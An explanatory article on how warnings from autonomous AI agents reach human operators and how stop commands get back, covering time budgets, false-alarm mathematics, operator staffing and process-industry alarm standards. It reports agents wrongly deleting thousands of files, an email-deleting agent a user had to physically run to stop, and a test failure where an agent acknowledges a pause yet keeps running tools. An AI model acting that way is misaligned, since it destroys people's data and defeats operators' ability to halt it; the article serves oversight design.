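# Emergency communication between autonomous AI systems and human operators

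## How a warning reaches a person and a command gets back

Emergency communication covers the signals, people and controls that let someone learn that an AI system has gone wrong, or has met something it cannot handle, and send it a command before harm occurs. An autonomous system carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Examples include a driverless car and a program that edits files on a company's server. The operator is the person who is responsible for responding to the system's warnings and can stop or correct it.

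The problem is much older than AI. An 1893 US statute required interstate railroads to install continuous brakes, which let the driver control the train's speed, as the legal scholar Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). The chemical industry and the airlines have since developed their own alarms and shutdown procedures, and much of the vocabulary now used for AI comes from them.

### One night, seven links

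In an invented example, a small engineering firm leaves a software agent running overnight on its file server to remove duplicate drawings. The agent is a program in which a language model chooses commands and ordinary software carries them out. At 2:00 a.m. it reaches a folder that somebody renamed the day before, treats the current drawings inside as old copies, and starts deleting them. The server keeps deleted files in a holding area until 2:40, when a routine job permanently erases them. The operator, the engineer on duty, is asleep at home. The setting is fairly ordinary, and Fortune (2026) has reported on always-on agents that are supposed to work while their users sleep.

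Seven things have to happen before 2:40. First, the firm's monitor, which is software or a sensor that watches the system and raises alerts, has to detect the problem. This one counts deletions at intervals and compares the count with a limit. Second, a paging service and a mobile network have to deliver the alert to the engineer's phone. Third, she has to notice it, which at that hour means waking up. Fourth, she has to understand it. "Deletions above limit, server 2" could mean a disaster or an agent that has found a large batch of real duplicates, so she opens a laptop and checks which files have gone. Fifth, she has to decide what to do. Sixth, she has to send the command, which involves entering a password and finding the right screen. Seventh, the command has to take effect.

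That final link is easy to forget because the job feels finished to the operator once she has pressed the button. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that in February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, used her phone to order an agent to stop deleting her email and then had to run to the computer it was working from.

### Alerts, alarms and pages

An alert is any signal meant to draw an operator's attention to a system. An alarm is an alert that requires a response within a limited time. A page is an alarm sent at any hour to a named person on duty, who must acknowledge it. In the engineering firm, the morning email listing the night's deletions is an alert, and the message that wakes the engineer is a page.

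An acknowledgement is the paging service's only evidence that a person has the message. If none arrives, the service can ring somebody else. Escalation means passing a problem to a person with more authority or knowledge, and either a machine or a person can do it. For example, the paging service might ring the IT manager because the engineer hasn't acknowledged the message, or the engineer might ring him herself because only he may shut down the server.

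Other writers use these words differently. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a handbook chapter by the engineers who run the company's services, uses "alert" for tickets and emails as well as pages. Process industries such as oil refining and chemical manufacturing follow the standard ISA-18.2, which defines an alert as a notice of an abnormal condition that does not meet the criteria for an alarm, according to exida's *When Is an Alarm Not an Alarm*. Exida's *Alarm Management* lists those criteria. An alarm must reach the operator rather than a manager or maintenance technician, indicate a problem (a pump that has stopped as planned does not qualify), and require a timely response.

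Google's engineers want every page to be actionable because a page can disrupt someone's sleep. They report that people who receive too many pages start to skim or ignore them, including the real ones. False alarms, which sound when no response is needed, waste people's attention. They are common where real failures are rare, because even a small error rate across many normal checks can produce more false alarms than real ones.

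### The time budget

Give each link a delay, from t₁ for detection to t₇ for the command taking effect, and let T be the time from the first wrong action to the point at which nobody can undo the harm. The chain works if

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ + t₆ + t₇ < T

For the engineering firm, T is 40 minutes. Suppose the same fault occurs on a Tuesday and again on a Friday some weeks later. All the numbers are invented.

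| Link | Tuesday (minutes) | Friday (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 | 15 |
| Delivery | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noticing | 4 | 12 |
| Understanding | 6 | 10 |
| Deciding | 2 | 3 |
| Sending the command | 1 | 1 |
| Command taking effect | 0.5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **16** | **46.5** |
| **Time to harm** | **40** | **40** |

On Tuesday the engineer stops the agent with 24 minutes to spare and restores the drawings from the holding area. By Friday somebody has set the monitor to run every fifteen minutes to reduce the load on the server, and the deletions begin just after a check. The engineer sleeps through the page. After ten minutes the paging service escalates to the IT manager, who answers two minutes later. He has the authority to stop anything but does not know the drawings, so he takes longer to see what is wrong. His command waits behind a queue of deletions that the agent has already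 issued. All seven links work on Friday, but five are slower than on Tuesday, and their combined delay lets the holding area empty six and a half minutes before the agent stops.

The delays add up, so saving a minute on any link helps equally, and shortening the monitor's interval is much easier than teaching people to wake faster. The average delay is misleading, though, because a chain that takes 20 minutes on a typical night but 50 on one night in ten will lose the drawings on that night. Alarm engineers in the process industries account for delays in a similar way, and their standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) has entries for "allowable response time" and "consequence threshold".

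T, the right-hand side of the inequality, is also partly a matter of choice. If the firm emptied its holding area at noon, T would be ten hours and Friday's delays would hardly matter. T also depends on what the agent does. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from a group of companies, universities and civil-society bodies, classes deleting data as irreversible, along with financial transactions and sending messages. Without a holding area, every deletion is immediately final. There is then no single deadline, and the damage equals the rate of loss multiplied by the total delay.

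That rate can be very high. According to one developer's account, relayed by Infobae in *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026), a coding agent wrongly deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or roughly 470 a second. At that speed, an agent would have deleted about 450,000 files in Tuesday's sixteen minutes, the good night. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not be effective against agents that act at superhuman speed or take irreversible actions.

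### Where the warning comes from

A warning can come from three sources: the firm's monitor, the agent itself, or an outsider who notices the effects.

A monitor can check a system from inside, by reading its logs and counting its commands, or from outside, by testing what a user would see. Google's engineers use both. Inside measurements can catch a problem before it happens, while outside tests find only problems already under way, though those problems are certain to be real. The engineering firm's count of delete commands is an inside measurement. An outside test would be a script that tries to open ten current drawings every few minutes.

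A monitor's value depends on its independence from the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls, in its section on agents, for monitoring that runs separately from the agent and does not rely on the agent's own reports. Independence is harder to achieve when the monitor is itself an AI model. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), such a monitor shares the weaknesses of the agent it watches, whereas simple rules behave predictably but cover few unforeseen failures.

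The agent can raise a warning before a doubtful step, by pausing to ask for human input, or after the damage. It has information that no monitor has, such as which instruction it is carrying out and how it has classified each file. But its warning depends on the component that may have failed. An agent that has classified current drawings as duplicates has nothing to report, and its log will record a night of successful work. A report can also come after T has run out. The agent in the 103-second case alerted the developer only after the files were gone. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a professor who returned from lunch to a similar note about his syllabus and lecture notes, which he later recovered from an online copy.

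The outsider might be a client in another time zone who opens a shared drawing and finds nothing there. Outsiders catch failures that the monitor and the agent both missed, but they tend to catch them late. They also may not know which system is responsible or whom to call, which adds an eighth delay to the chain. Perez recounts that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents.

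### What the operator can send back

The mildest reply is to answer the agent's question. The agent asks whether the renamed folder holds old copies, the engineer replies that it does not, and the agent continues its work. She can also correct the agent mid-task by telling it to leave that folder alone. She can pause the work so that it can resume later, or stop the task altogether. She can go further and cut off the agent's access by cancelling the password or digital key it uses to reach the server.

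Most of these commands are less drastic than an emergency stop. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) distinguishes the two because an intervention is temporary and the automated system takes over again afterwards. In his example of a self-parking car, the driver can pause the car while a group of small children walks past, take the wheel to keep it off tree roots, or make it turn sooner.

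The milder replies, such as a pause, need the agent's cooperation. The test scenarios in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) require a pausing agent to stop changing things, hold or cancel its queued operations, save its place, report that it has paused and wait for clearance. In one failure they describe, the agent acknowledges the pause but keeps running its tools. Cutting off access does not need the agent's cooperation because, as Perez explains, a language model only requests an action, and a conventional program executes it. Once somebody revokes the program's credentials, it cannot carry out the model's requests.

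Stronger replies stop more useful work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the software suspends only the steps that depend on the disputed action. The firm's agent could go on indexing drawings while its deletions wait for a human. No reply restores drawings that have already been deleted, so someone has to be responsible for doing that separately.

### Safe states and silence

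If the file agent pauses at 2:16, the firm loses part of a night's tidying. An airliner at cruising altitude cannot pause, because it must keep moving to stay up. To stop, it has to fly to a runway and land, with a person or system in control throughout. Other machines fall between these two. Perez writes that anyone may stop an escalator, which is generally safer stopped, but that abruptly halting a chemical plant can release the heat and pressure that the running process contains, and that halting one train affects the trains behind it.

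The safe state is the condition a system enters when it must stop, such as parked for a car or paused for a program. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt "in a safe state", though Perez complains that the Act leaves open what counts as one. The answer is not always obvious even for software, since an agent that freezes halfway through moving a folder of drawings may leave half of them in each place.

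Somebody therefore has to choose the safe state in advance. An operator with a few minutes left cannot work it out from first principles, and some safe states need preparation, such as a saved copy or a stretch of road with room to pull over. The connection to the operator may also have failed. Process plants commonly allow for this by designing shutdown equipment so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards its safe state.

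The same reasoning applies when the connection works but nobody answers. The timeout default is what the system does if nobody answers in time. It might carry on, pause, go to its safe state or escalate to the next person, and designers disagree about which. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a pause can carry a time limit after which the agent resumes, so silence counts as permission. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* counts resuming without explicit clearance as a failure. The stricter rule is surely right for an agent that deletes files. It would be a poor rule for an aircraft, because some controller has to keep flying it while it waits for clearance.

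A good default changes the time budget. If the firm lets its monitor pause the agent without asking anyone, only detection and the command taking effect have to fit inside T. On Friday those two steps take 20 minutes, compared with 46.5 for the full chain. Human delays still keep the agent waiting, but they no longer lead to lost drawings. Perez observes that the safest arrangement is sometimes one in which the machine stops itself before summoning a person. However, every false alarm halts the night's work. Automatic pausing is also too slow for the fastest cases. Even on Tuesday, the two steps take two and a half minutes, longer than the 103 seconds available, so the check has to come before the deletion.

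### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether, in practice, a warning can reach a person and a command can get back in the time available. Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions, such as how many alarms will be false if failures are rare, but not whether actual operators and machines meet those assumptions. Standards and laws specify what designers must provide. They are weak evidence that anyone provides it, or that it works.

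Laboratory experiments can isolate a single link and time it, often to a fraction of a second, but their participants know they are in a study and seldom wait through months of quiet before an alarm. Operating records from hospitals, vehicle fleets and software companies cover those months under real workloads, but they contain only what somebody logged and, for companies, chose to publish.

Incident investigations come closest to showing a whole chain of events in order, with times. They cannot give a failure rate, because nobody investigates the cases in which the alert woke the engineer. Press accounts of AI agents are even weaker evidence. The 103-second figure comes from the developer itself. When a finished season of a Swedish television show vanished from a production server, newspaper sources blamed an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed "the human factor", according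 to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

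## What theory predicts about false alarms and waiting times

The engineering firm's monitor compares the number of deletions with a set limit. A low limit wakes the engineer when the agent is only deleting a large batch of real duplicates, while a high one lets the agent delete a folder of current drawings before anyone hears about it. If the engineer looks after many machines, even a prompt page may have to wait while she deals with another. Signal detection theory and queueing theory, two branches of mathematics much older than AI agents, cover where to set the limit and how long pages wait.

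### Hits, misses and the threshold

Signal detection theory describes how a person or a device decides whether ambiguous evidence contains a signal. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* uses the example of a British radar operator in the Second World War, who had to judge whether the dots on his screen were enemy aircraft or noise. If aircraft were there, alerting the air base was a hit and keeping quiet was a miss. If the sky was empty, an alert was a false alarm and keeping quiet was a correct rejection.

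A monitor can make the same judgement with numbers by giving a suspicion score to every agent session, meaning one run of an agent from its instructions to its last action. Dangerous sessions tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, because some harmless sessions delete thousands of files for good reasons and some dangerous ones look routine. The threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. The hit rate is the share of dangerous sessions that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that do. Lowering the threshold increases both rates.

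How good a bargain the threshold can offer depends on the overlap. The theory measures this with a quantity called sensitivity, or d′, which is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, in standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

hit rate = Φ(d′ − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−c)

where c is the threshold, counted in standard deviations above the average harmless score, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A monitor that catches 95% of dangerous sessions and flags 1% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 4, which is very good. Anyone with access to the settings can change c in a few seconds. Increasing d′ takes a better monitor, with more information about each session or a better way of interpreting it.

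### Why most alarms about rare events are false

If a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, 10 of them dangerous, that very good monitor catches an average of 9.5 dangerous sessions a day. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless ones, or about 1,000. The operators therefore receive about 1,009 alarms a day, of which 9.5 are true.

The share of alarms that are true is the positive predictive value, and here it is 0.94%. The general formula is Bayes' rule. If D means that a session is dangerous and A that the monitor raises an alarm, then

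P(D | A) = P(A | D) P(D) / [P(A | D) P(D) + P(A | not D) P(not D)]

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are both dangerous and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all sessions that are flagged. For this company, the formula gives 0.95 × 0.0001 / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999), or 0.0094.

P(D) is the base rate, the share of all sessions that are dangerous, whatever the monitor reports. People tend to leave it out when they estimate how likely an alarm is to be real. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

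Collision warnings in cars have the same difficulty. Real collisions are so rare that even if a sensitive system has a low false-alarm rate, most of its warnings will be false. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect ...*, a paper on automated alerts, cites Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), among other sources, for the point that rare hazards increase false alarms if the designer also wants few misses.

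Axelsson studied software that detects intruders on a computer network. He imagined a small site with 100,000 events a day and two intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion, the false-alarm rate had to be as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be true. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, about 58% of the alarms were true. If the false-alarm rate rose to one in 1,000 instead, there were 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of the alarms were true. He thought nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

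For the agent company, too, the false-alarm rate has the most effect on the share of alarms that are true. If its monitor caught every dangerous session instead of 95% of them, that share would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% while still catching 95% would raise it to about 8.7%, but this requires a higher d′. If the company instead raises the alarm threshold until the false-alarm rate reaches 0.1%, the monitor catches only about 81% of dangerous sessions.

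If agents become safer while the monitor stays the same, a smaller share of its alarms will be true. Suppose better training reduces the dangerous sessions from 10 a day to one. The operators still receive about 1,000 alarms a day, but the share that are true falls from about one in 100 to about one in 1,000.

The unit a monitor checks also matters. If it checks every command instead of every session, with a 1% false-alarm rate per command, it will flag about 39% of harmless 50-command sessions, assuming the errors are independent. A buyer can therefore conclude little from a vendor's advertised false-alarm rate of 1% without knowing whether it is per command or per session.

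The company can reduce false alarms in two ways without changing the first monitor's error rates. One is to monitor fewer sessions. If only 5,000 of the 100,000 have permission to delete anything, and all ten dangerous sessions are among them, the monitor raises about 59 alarms a day and 16% of them are true. The other is to add a second check after the first. If that check also passes 95% of true alarms and 1% of false ones, about 19 alarms a day reach a person, and nearly half of them are true. However, the two checks together miss about one dangerous session a day, compared with one every two days for the first monitor alone. These figures also assume that the second check's errors are independent of the first's. A second copy of the same AI model would probably flag the same harmless sessions, and then most of the false alarms would get through.

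### When a doubtful alarm is worth raising

It is tempting to conclude that an alarm with a 0.94% chance of being true should never wake anybody, but that depends on what the mistakes cost. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm, C_miss the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a particular session is dangerous, given everything the monitor knows about it. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

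p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, alerting is worthwhile once the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It can therefore be rational to page someone with an alarm that is nearly always wrong. People accept similar odds from smoke detectors, which mostly go off because of cooking.

The rule applies to each session separately, and the average can hide alarms that aren't worth raising. Under the bell-curve assumption, a session that barely crosses the original threshold has about a 0.04% chance of being dangerous. That is too low to justify an alarm, so the company should raise the threshold somewhat. The following table gives the daily loss, counting one false alarm as one unit.

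| Arrangement | Dangerous sessions caught | False alarms a day | Share of alarms true | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 0 | n/a | 10,000 |
| Original threshold | 95% | 1,000 | 0.94% | 1,500 |
| Cheapest threshold | 92% | 515 | 1.8% | 1,310 |
| Threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 81% | 100 | 7.5% | 1,990 |
| Threshold at which half the alarms are true | 54% | 5 | 50% | 4,600 |
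| Better monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 95% | 100 | 8.7% | 600 |

At the threshold with the lowest total cost, more than 98% of alarms are false. A company that required half of its alarms to be correct would pay more than three times as much, because it would miss almost half of the dangerous sessions. Using the better monitor saves more than any change to the threshold.

All of this depends on knowing the base rate and the two costs. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues point out that users often set the threshold themselves, and that nobody knew whether they could do it adequately. In their experiments, they told people how common faults were and asked them to sort intact products from faulty ones. The manager of a new AI agent is unlikely to have that figure, since the failures that matter most may not have happened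 yet.

The rule also hides an assumption about people. It treats an alarm as though it prevents the harm, which means that the operator responds to the thousandth alarm as well as to the first. Suppose instead that she acts on a true alarm with probability r. Each page still interrupts her, whether or not she acts on it, so a false alarm costs as much as before. The condition then becomes

p > C_false / (C_false + r × C_miss)

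With r at 1, the cutoff is 0.1%, as before. If she acts on only one true alarm in ten, the cutoff rises to about 1%, and the original monitor's average alarm, at 0.94%, is no longer worth sending. The simple rule also treats r as constant, so it leaves out alarm fatigue. If repeated false alarms teach her to doubt later ones, as the experiments described later suggest, then the threshold that the rule picks as best will lower r, and the calculation behind it will no longer hold.

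The designer should therefore tune the monitor and the person as a pair. *Dual-Task Performance* reports Sorkin and Woods's finding that a person with an automated detector may do better than a person alone only if the detector's false-alarm rate is fairly low. A threshold that is best for the detector alone can be bad for the pair. The cost rule still helps determine whether an alarm could be worth sending, but it gives only a lower limit on the threshold, because any loss of attention raises the best setting.

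### Compliance and reliance

So far r has covered only what the operator does when an alarm sounds, but what she does between alarms also matters. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, the tendency to act when the alarm sounds, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing while it is silent. A pilot with a carburettor ice warning light complies by turning on the heat when the light comes on, and relies on the light by not checking for ice while it is off.

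Some trust in both a monitor's alarms and its silence is sensible, but the two can deserve very different amounts. With the original threshold, fewer than one alarm in 100 is true, so an operator could reasonably doubt every alarm. The operator could also trust the monitor's silence almost completely, because about 99,000 sessions a day raise no alarm and, on average, only one of them every two days is dangerous, or roughly one in 198,000.

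In theory, moving the threshold changes compliance and reliance in opposite directions. A higher threshold makes each alarm more believable but each silence less so, because more of the dangerous sessions go unflagged. Meyer lists other influences on the two responses, including the task and the operator. People also may not keep the two responses separate. A false alarm might make someone distrust the whole system, including its silences. *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* describes an experiment on whether the two are independent.

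Reliance on silence carries its own risk because a crashed monitor is also silent. The figure of one in 198,000 holds only while the monitor is running and receiving data. On the firm's bad Friday, up to fifteen minutes of silence meant only that the monitor had not yet run its next check. An operator who relies on silence needs a separate sign that the monitor is working, such as a regular message whose absence triggers an alarm.

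### How many machines one person can supervise

Operators have to check every alarm, true or false, so the choice of threshold also affects how many operators the company needs. If each of its 1,009 daily alarms takes five minutes to check, the work adds up to about 84 hours a day, and at least four people have to be on duty around the clock. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the work would take about nine hours a day.

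Robotics researchers have a simple formula for how far one person's attention will stretch. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the observation that a robot's performance declines the longer its user ignores it. Their example is a robot that travels in whatever compass direction the user sets and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. The neglect time is how long it takes to drop below an acceptable level of performance. The interaction time is how long the user needs to get it going again. Fan-out, the number of robots that one person can run effectively, is

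fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

If an agent can run for nine minutes unattended and then needs one minute of help, one operator can look after ten agents. While she helps one, the other nine are working, and by the time she has helped all ten, the first needs her again.

The formula suggests that a designer can increase fan-out by lengthening the neglect time or shortening the interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich note that the easiest way to lengthen the neglect time is to slow the robot down, which is usually counterproductive. Interaction time is hard to shorten because operators spend most of it thinking rather than pressing buttons. It also grows with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. Neglect time depends partly on the user, since users who do not trust a robot step in sooner.

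Fan-out also assumes that help begins the moment a machine needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of people supervising unmanned aircraft, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting:

fan-out = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time)

If each agent in the earlier example waits two minutes before its one minute of help, fan-out drops from ten to four.

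A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another or because she has not noticed that it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, and waits caused by unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time when few plans needed changing and 72% when many did. Adding both kinds of waiting to the formula cut the predicted capacity by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much the computer helped.

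More help from the computer was not always better. In one version, it highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended ways to avoid them, and the participants became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the aircraft. The most automated version used a timeout default, arming and firing the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This reduced the work, but predicted capacity still fell by 36% because people failed to notice problems the automation did not handle.

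With only three people using each version, the percentages are rough, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from them. They also describe the corrected formula as an upper limit rather than a prediction. More recent work on driverless cars is a little more encouraging. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to guide cars remotely past road works, found that operators could handle several requests in parallel within certain limits. Those limits depended more on how long a car could go without attention and whether colleagues could pick up missed requests. However, the operators in the study were alert and fresh, which is hard to guarantee during a night shift.

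### The queue on an ordinary day

Fan-out calculations use averages, but requests arrive irregularly. Three may come in ten seconds and then none for half a minute. Telephone companies faced the same problem in the early twentieth century, and the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang worked out how many lines and operators an exchange needed. Call centres still use one of his formulas, Erlang C, to calculate the probability that a caller has to wait. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) applies it to remote operators who assist driverless cars.

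Let N be the number of operators and S the average time that a request takes. Let a be the arrival rate multiplied by S, which is the average number of operators at work at any moment. Then

X = (aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − a)

P(wait) = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + X)

mean wait = P(wait) × S / (N − a)

The terms from 1 to aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! are the relative chances that the system contains 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N − 1 requests, which leaves at least one operator free. X is the relative chance that it contains N or more, so a new request has to wait. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution (most are short and a few are long), and that nobody gives up waiting.

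Suppose a fleet of machines sends 10 requests a minute, each takes 30 seconds to handle, and seven operators are on duty. Then a is 5, X is about 54.3, and the other terms add up to about 113.1. The probability of waiting is 54.3/167.4, or about 32%, and the mean wait is about 5 seconds. Only about 4% of requests wait more than half a minute, which is excellent service for most purposes.

The wait is also quite sensitive to the number of operators. With eight operators, the mean wait is under 2 seconds, and with six it is about 18. Five have just enough capacity for the average load, but the queue tends to grow without limit because they can't save idle time for busy periods. Seven may already be slightly too few, although a manager who sees them working only 71% of the time may be tempted to send two home. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse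 once they were busy for more than 70% of the time.

If demand triples to 30 requests a minute, seven operators who take 30 seconds per request can answer only 14 a minute, so the queue grows by 16 a minute. After half an hour, 480 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about 34 minutes. Erlang C does not apply here because it requires N to be greater than a. If the requests are alarms, this is an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than operators can handle them.

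The delays also outlast the surge in demand. If demand returns to its normal 10 requests a minute after that half-hour, the operators can reduce the queue by only four requests a minute, so they need another two hours to clear it. Urgent requests sent during those two hours have to wait in the same queue.

### When one cause produces every request

Demand can triple when many machines meet the same problem. Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently of one another. That is reasonable for callers who each have their own reasons for ringing, and often for machines confused by different things in different places. The assumption fails when a power cut knocks out traffic lights across a large part of a city, as in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, or when a faulty update reaches every agent on the same night.

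A burst of simultaneous requests barely changes the long-run average. The fleet in the example sends 14,400 requests on a normal day. If 300 machines all ask for help at the same moment, the daily total rises by about 2%, too little to notice on a monthly chart. But the last of the 300 waits about 21 minutes, and the queue takes 75 minutes to clear. If the problem is unfamiliar and each answer takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, the seven operators can answer only seven requests a minute, too few even for ordinary demand.

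*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns* shows the same gap on a national scale. It assumes that a driverless car needs help once every 397 hours, Waymo's disengagement rate in California in 2018, and that each request takes five minutes to handle. On those figures, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. But an emergency that stopped many cars together could produce 147,000 requests at once, nearly eight for every operator, even counting those off shift. The 2018 rate is badly out of date, but better cars would not solve the problem. If cars needed help less often, a company that planned for average demand would employ fewer operators, so each would face more requests in an emergency that stopped every car.

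Queueing theory can model demand that arrives in batches. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied a proposed support centre where a car that needs help simulates many possible futures and sends each to a different operator, so each request creates a batch of jobs. They compare the resulting queue to a reservoir, which rises suddenly in a storm and then drains gradually. Their method aims to set staffing high enough to keep the chance of overflow below a chosen limit. They distinguish between having an operator free for part of a new batch and having enough free for all of it, because these targets can require very different numbers of staff when batches are large.

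A larger operation also loses much of its advantage when requests arrive in batches. In an ordinary queue, random bunching evens out as the operation grows. If demand triples permanently, the company can go from seven operators to 18, rather than 21, and keep the mean wait under 4 seconds. But when a common cause makes every machine send a request, doubling the fleet doubles the batch, and the company needs twice as many operators to clear it in the same time. Daw and colleagues therefore express staffing as a ratio of operators to batch size. They still conclude that a remote centre needs far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car, but their batches come mainly from simulation, so this doesn't establish how a centre would cope with a citywide power cut.

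They also mention two other ways in which requests cluster. In one, an outside event such as a power cut raises the rate for every car. In the other, each request makes another more likely, as when a stopped car blocks the car behind it, which then also requests help. This second kind is especially bad for a slow support centre, because the longer the first car waits, the more cars get stuck behind it and need help too.

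False alarms can share a cause too. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate may flag 1,000 harmless sessions every day. Another with about the same long-run average may flag almost none for three months, then flag every session in one day after somebody changes a log format. Operators can plan staffing only for the steady monitor.

### Priority rules, spare staff and timeout defaults

A priority rule puts urgent requests at the front of the queue. Suppose 3 of the 30 requests a minute are urgent during the tripled demand. An operator finishes a job about every four seconds, so an urgent request waits about 5 seconds, even with hundreds of others in line. But a routine request that arrives after half an hour waits about 44 minutes instead of 34. The rule adds no capacity, so the queue still grows by 16 requests a minute.

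A priority queue also needs a way to tell which requests are urgent, which is another detection problem with its own misses and false alarms. Sorting can also fail when one event affects many machines. If a blackout leads half of the machines to mark their requests as urgent, 15 urgent requests arrive every minute and the operators can answer only 14. The backlog of urgent requests then grows, and the most important ones wait behind others with the same label.

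Each extra operator can handle two requests a minute. To keep up with 30 requests a minute, the company needs at least 16 operators, and 18 to restore the normal level of service, 11 of whom would have little to do most of the time. People on call are cheaper, but if they need ten minutes to log in, 160 requests are already waiting when they start. The company can also borrow staff from another region, unless the same fault has struck there too, as happens when a faulty update goes to every agent worldwide.

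A timeout default limits the harm a long wait can cause, though it does not make operators answer sooner. Suppose each machine goes to its safe state after two minutes without an answer, and its request then leaves the queue. During the tripled demand, the operators still answer 14 requests a minute, and the other 16 machines stop by themselves. The queue levels off at about 60 requests instead of reaching 480, and no machine spends half an hour in a doubtful condition.

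After half an hour, though, about 420 machines are in their safe state. Paused file agents do little harm there, but a car that halts in a junction may block an ambulance and cause the next car to ask for help. If each machine needs a person's permission to restart, the default only moves the queue to later in the night. That is worthwhile if waiting is harmless once a machine has stopped. It works best if the machines can check for themselves that the problem has passed, or if one operator can release a whole group that stopped for the same reason.

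## What standards and laws require of alarms and stop controls

Queueing theory can predict how long an alarm will wait only if we know how often alarms arrive and how long each one takes to handle. Standards for oil refineries and chemical plants avoid the need for these figures by capping how many alarms one operator should receive. Rules in other sectors mostly specify colours, buttons and contact procedures, and a few set a deadline in seconds.

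### Alarm limits in process plants

Three documents set the norms for alarms in process plants. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body. ISA-18.2 is an American standard, and IEC 62682 is the international one. The American committee drew on EEMUA 191, and the international committee extended the American standard, so the broad agreement among the three documents is not independent.

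Their basic rule is that an alarm must require the operator to do something. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' safety group, describes how a plant team applies this rule by reviewing each possible alarm, deciding whether to keep it, and recording why. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) says operators should also know from training or instructions what to do next and in what order. The engineering firm's alarm "Deletions above limit, server 2" would fail this test until somebody wrote down what the engineer should check and when she should stop the agent.

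The IChemE Safety Centre takes its alarm-rate figures from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems*, was published in 2024. Each operator's console should average about one alarm every ten minutes; two is suboptimal, and more than two is poor. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five. The gap between the two thresholds prevents a plant with a rate near ten from entering and leaving flood every few minutes. Floods should take up less than 1% of the time, or about 14 minutes a day.

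The standards also recommend that about 80% of alarms be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. A high-priority label helps an operator choose between alarms only if few of them have it.

Real plants have been a long way from these targets. The Energy Institute set EEMUA's recommendations beside actual figures from three industries:

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
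| Average alarms a day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Alarms standing at any time | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Low / medium / high priority (%) | 80 / 15 / 5 | 25 / 40 / 35 | 25 / 40 / 35 | 25 / 40 / 35 |

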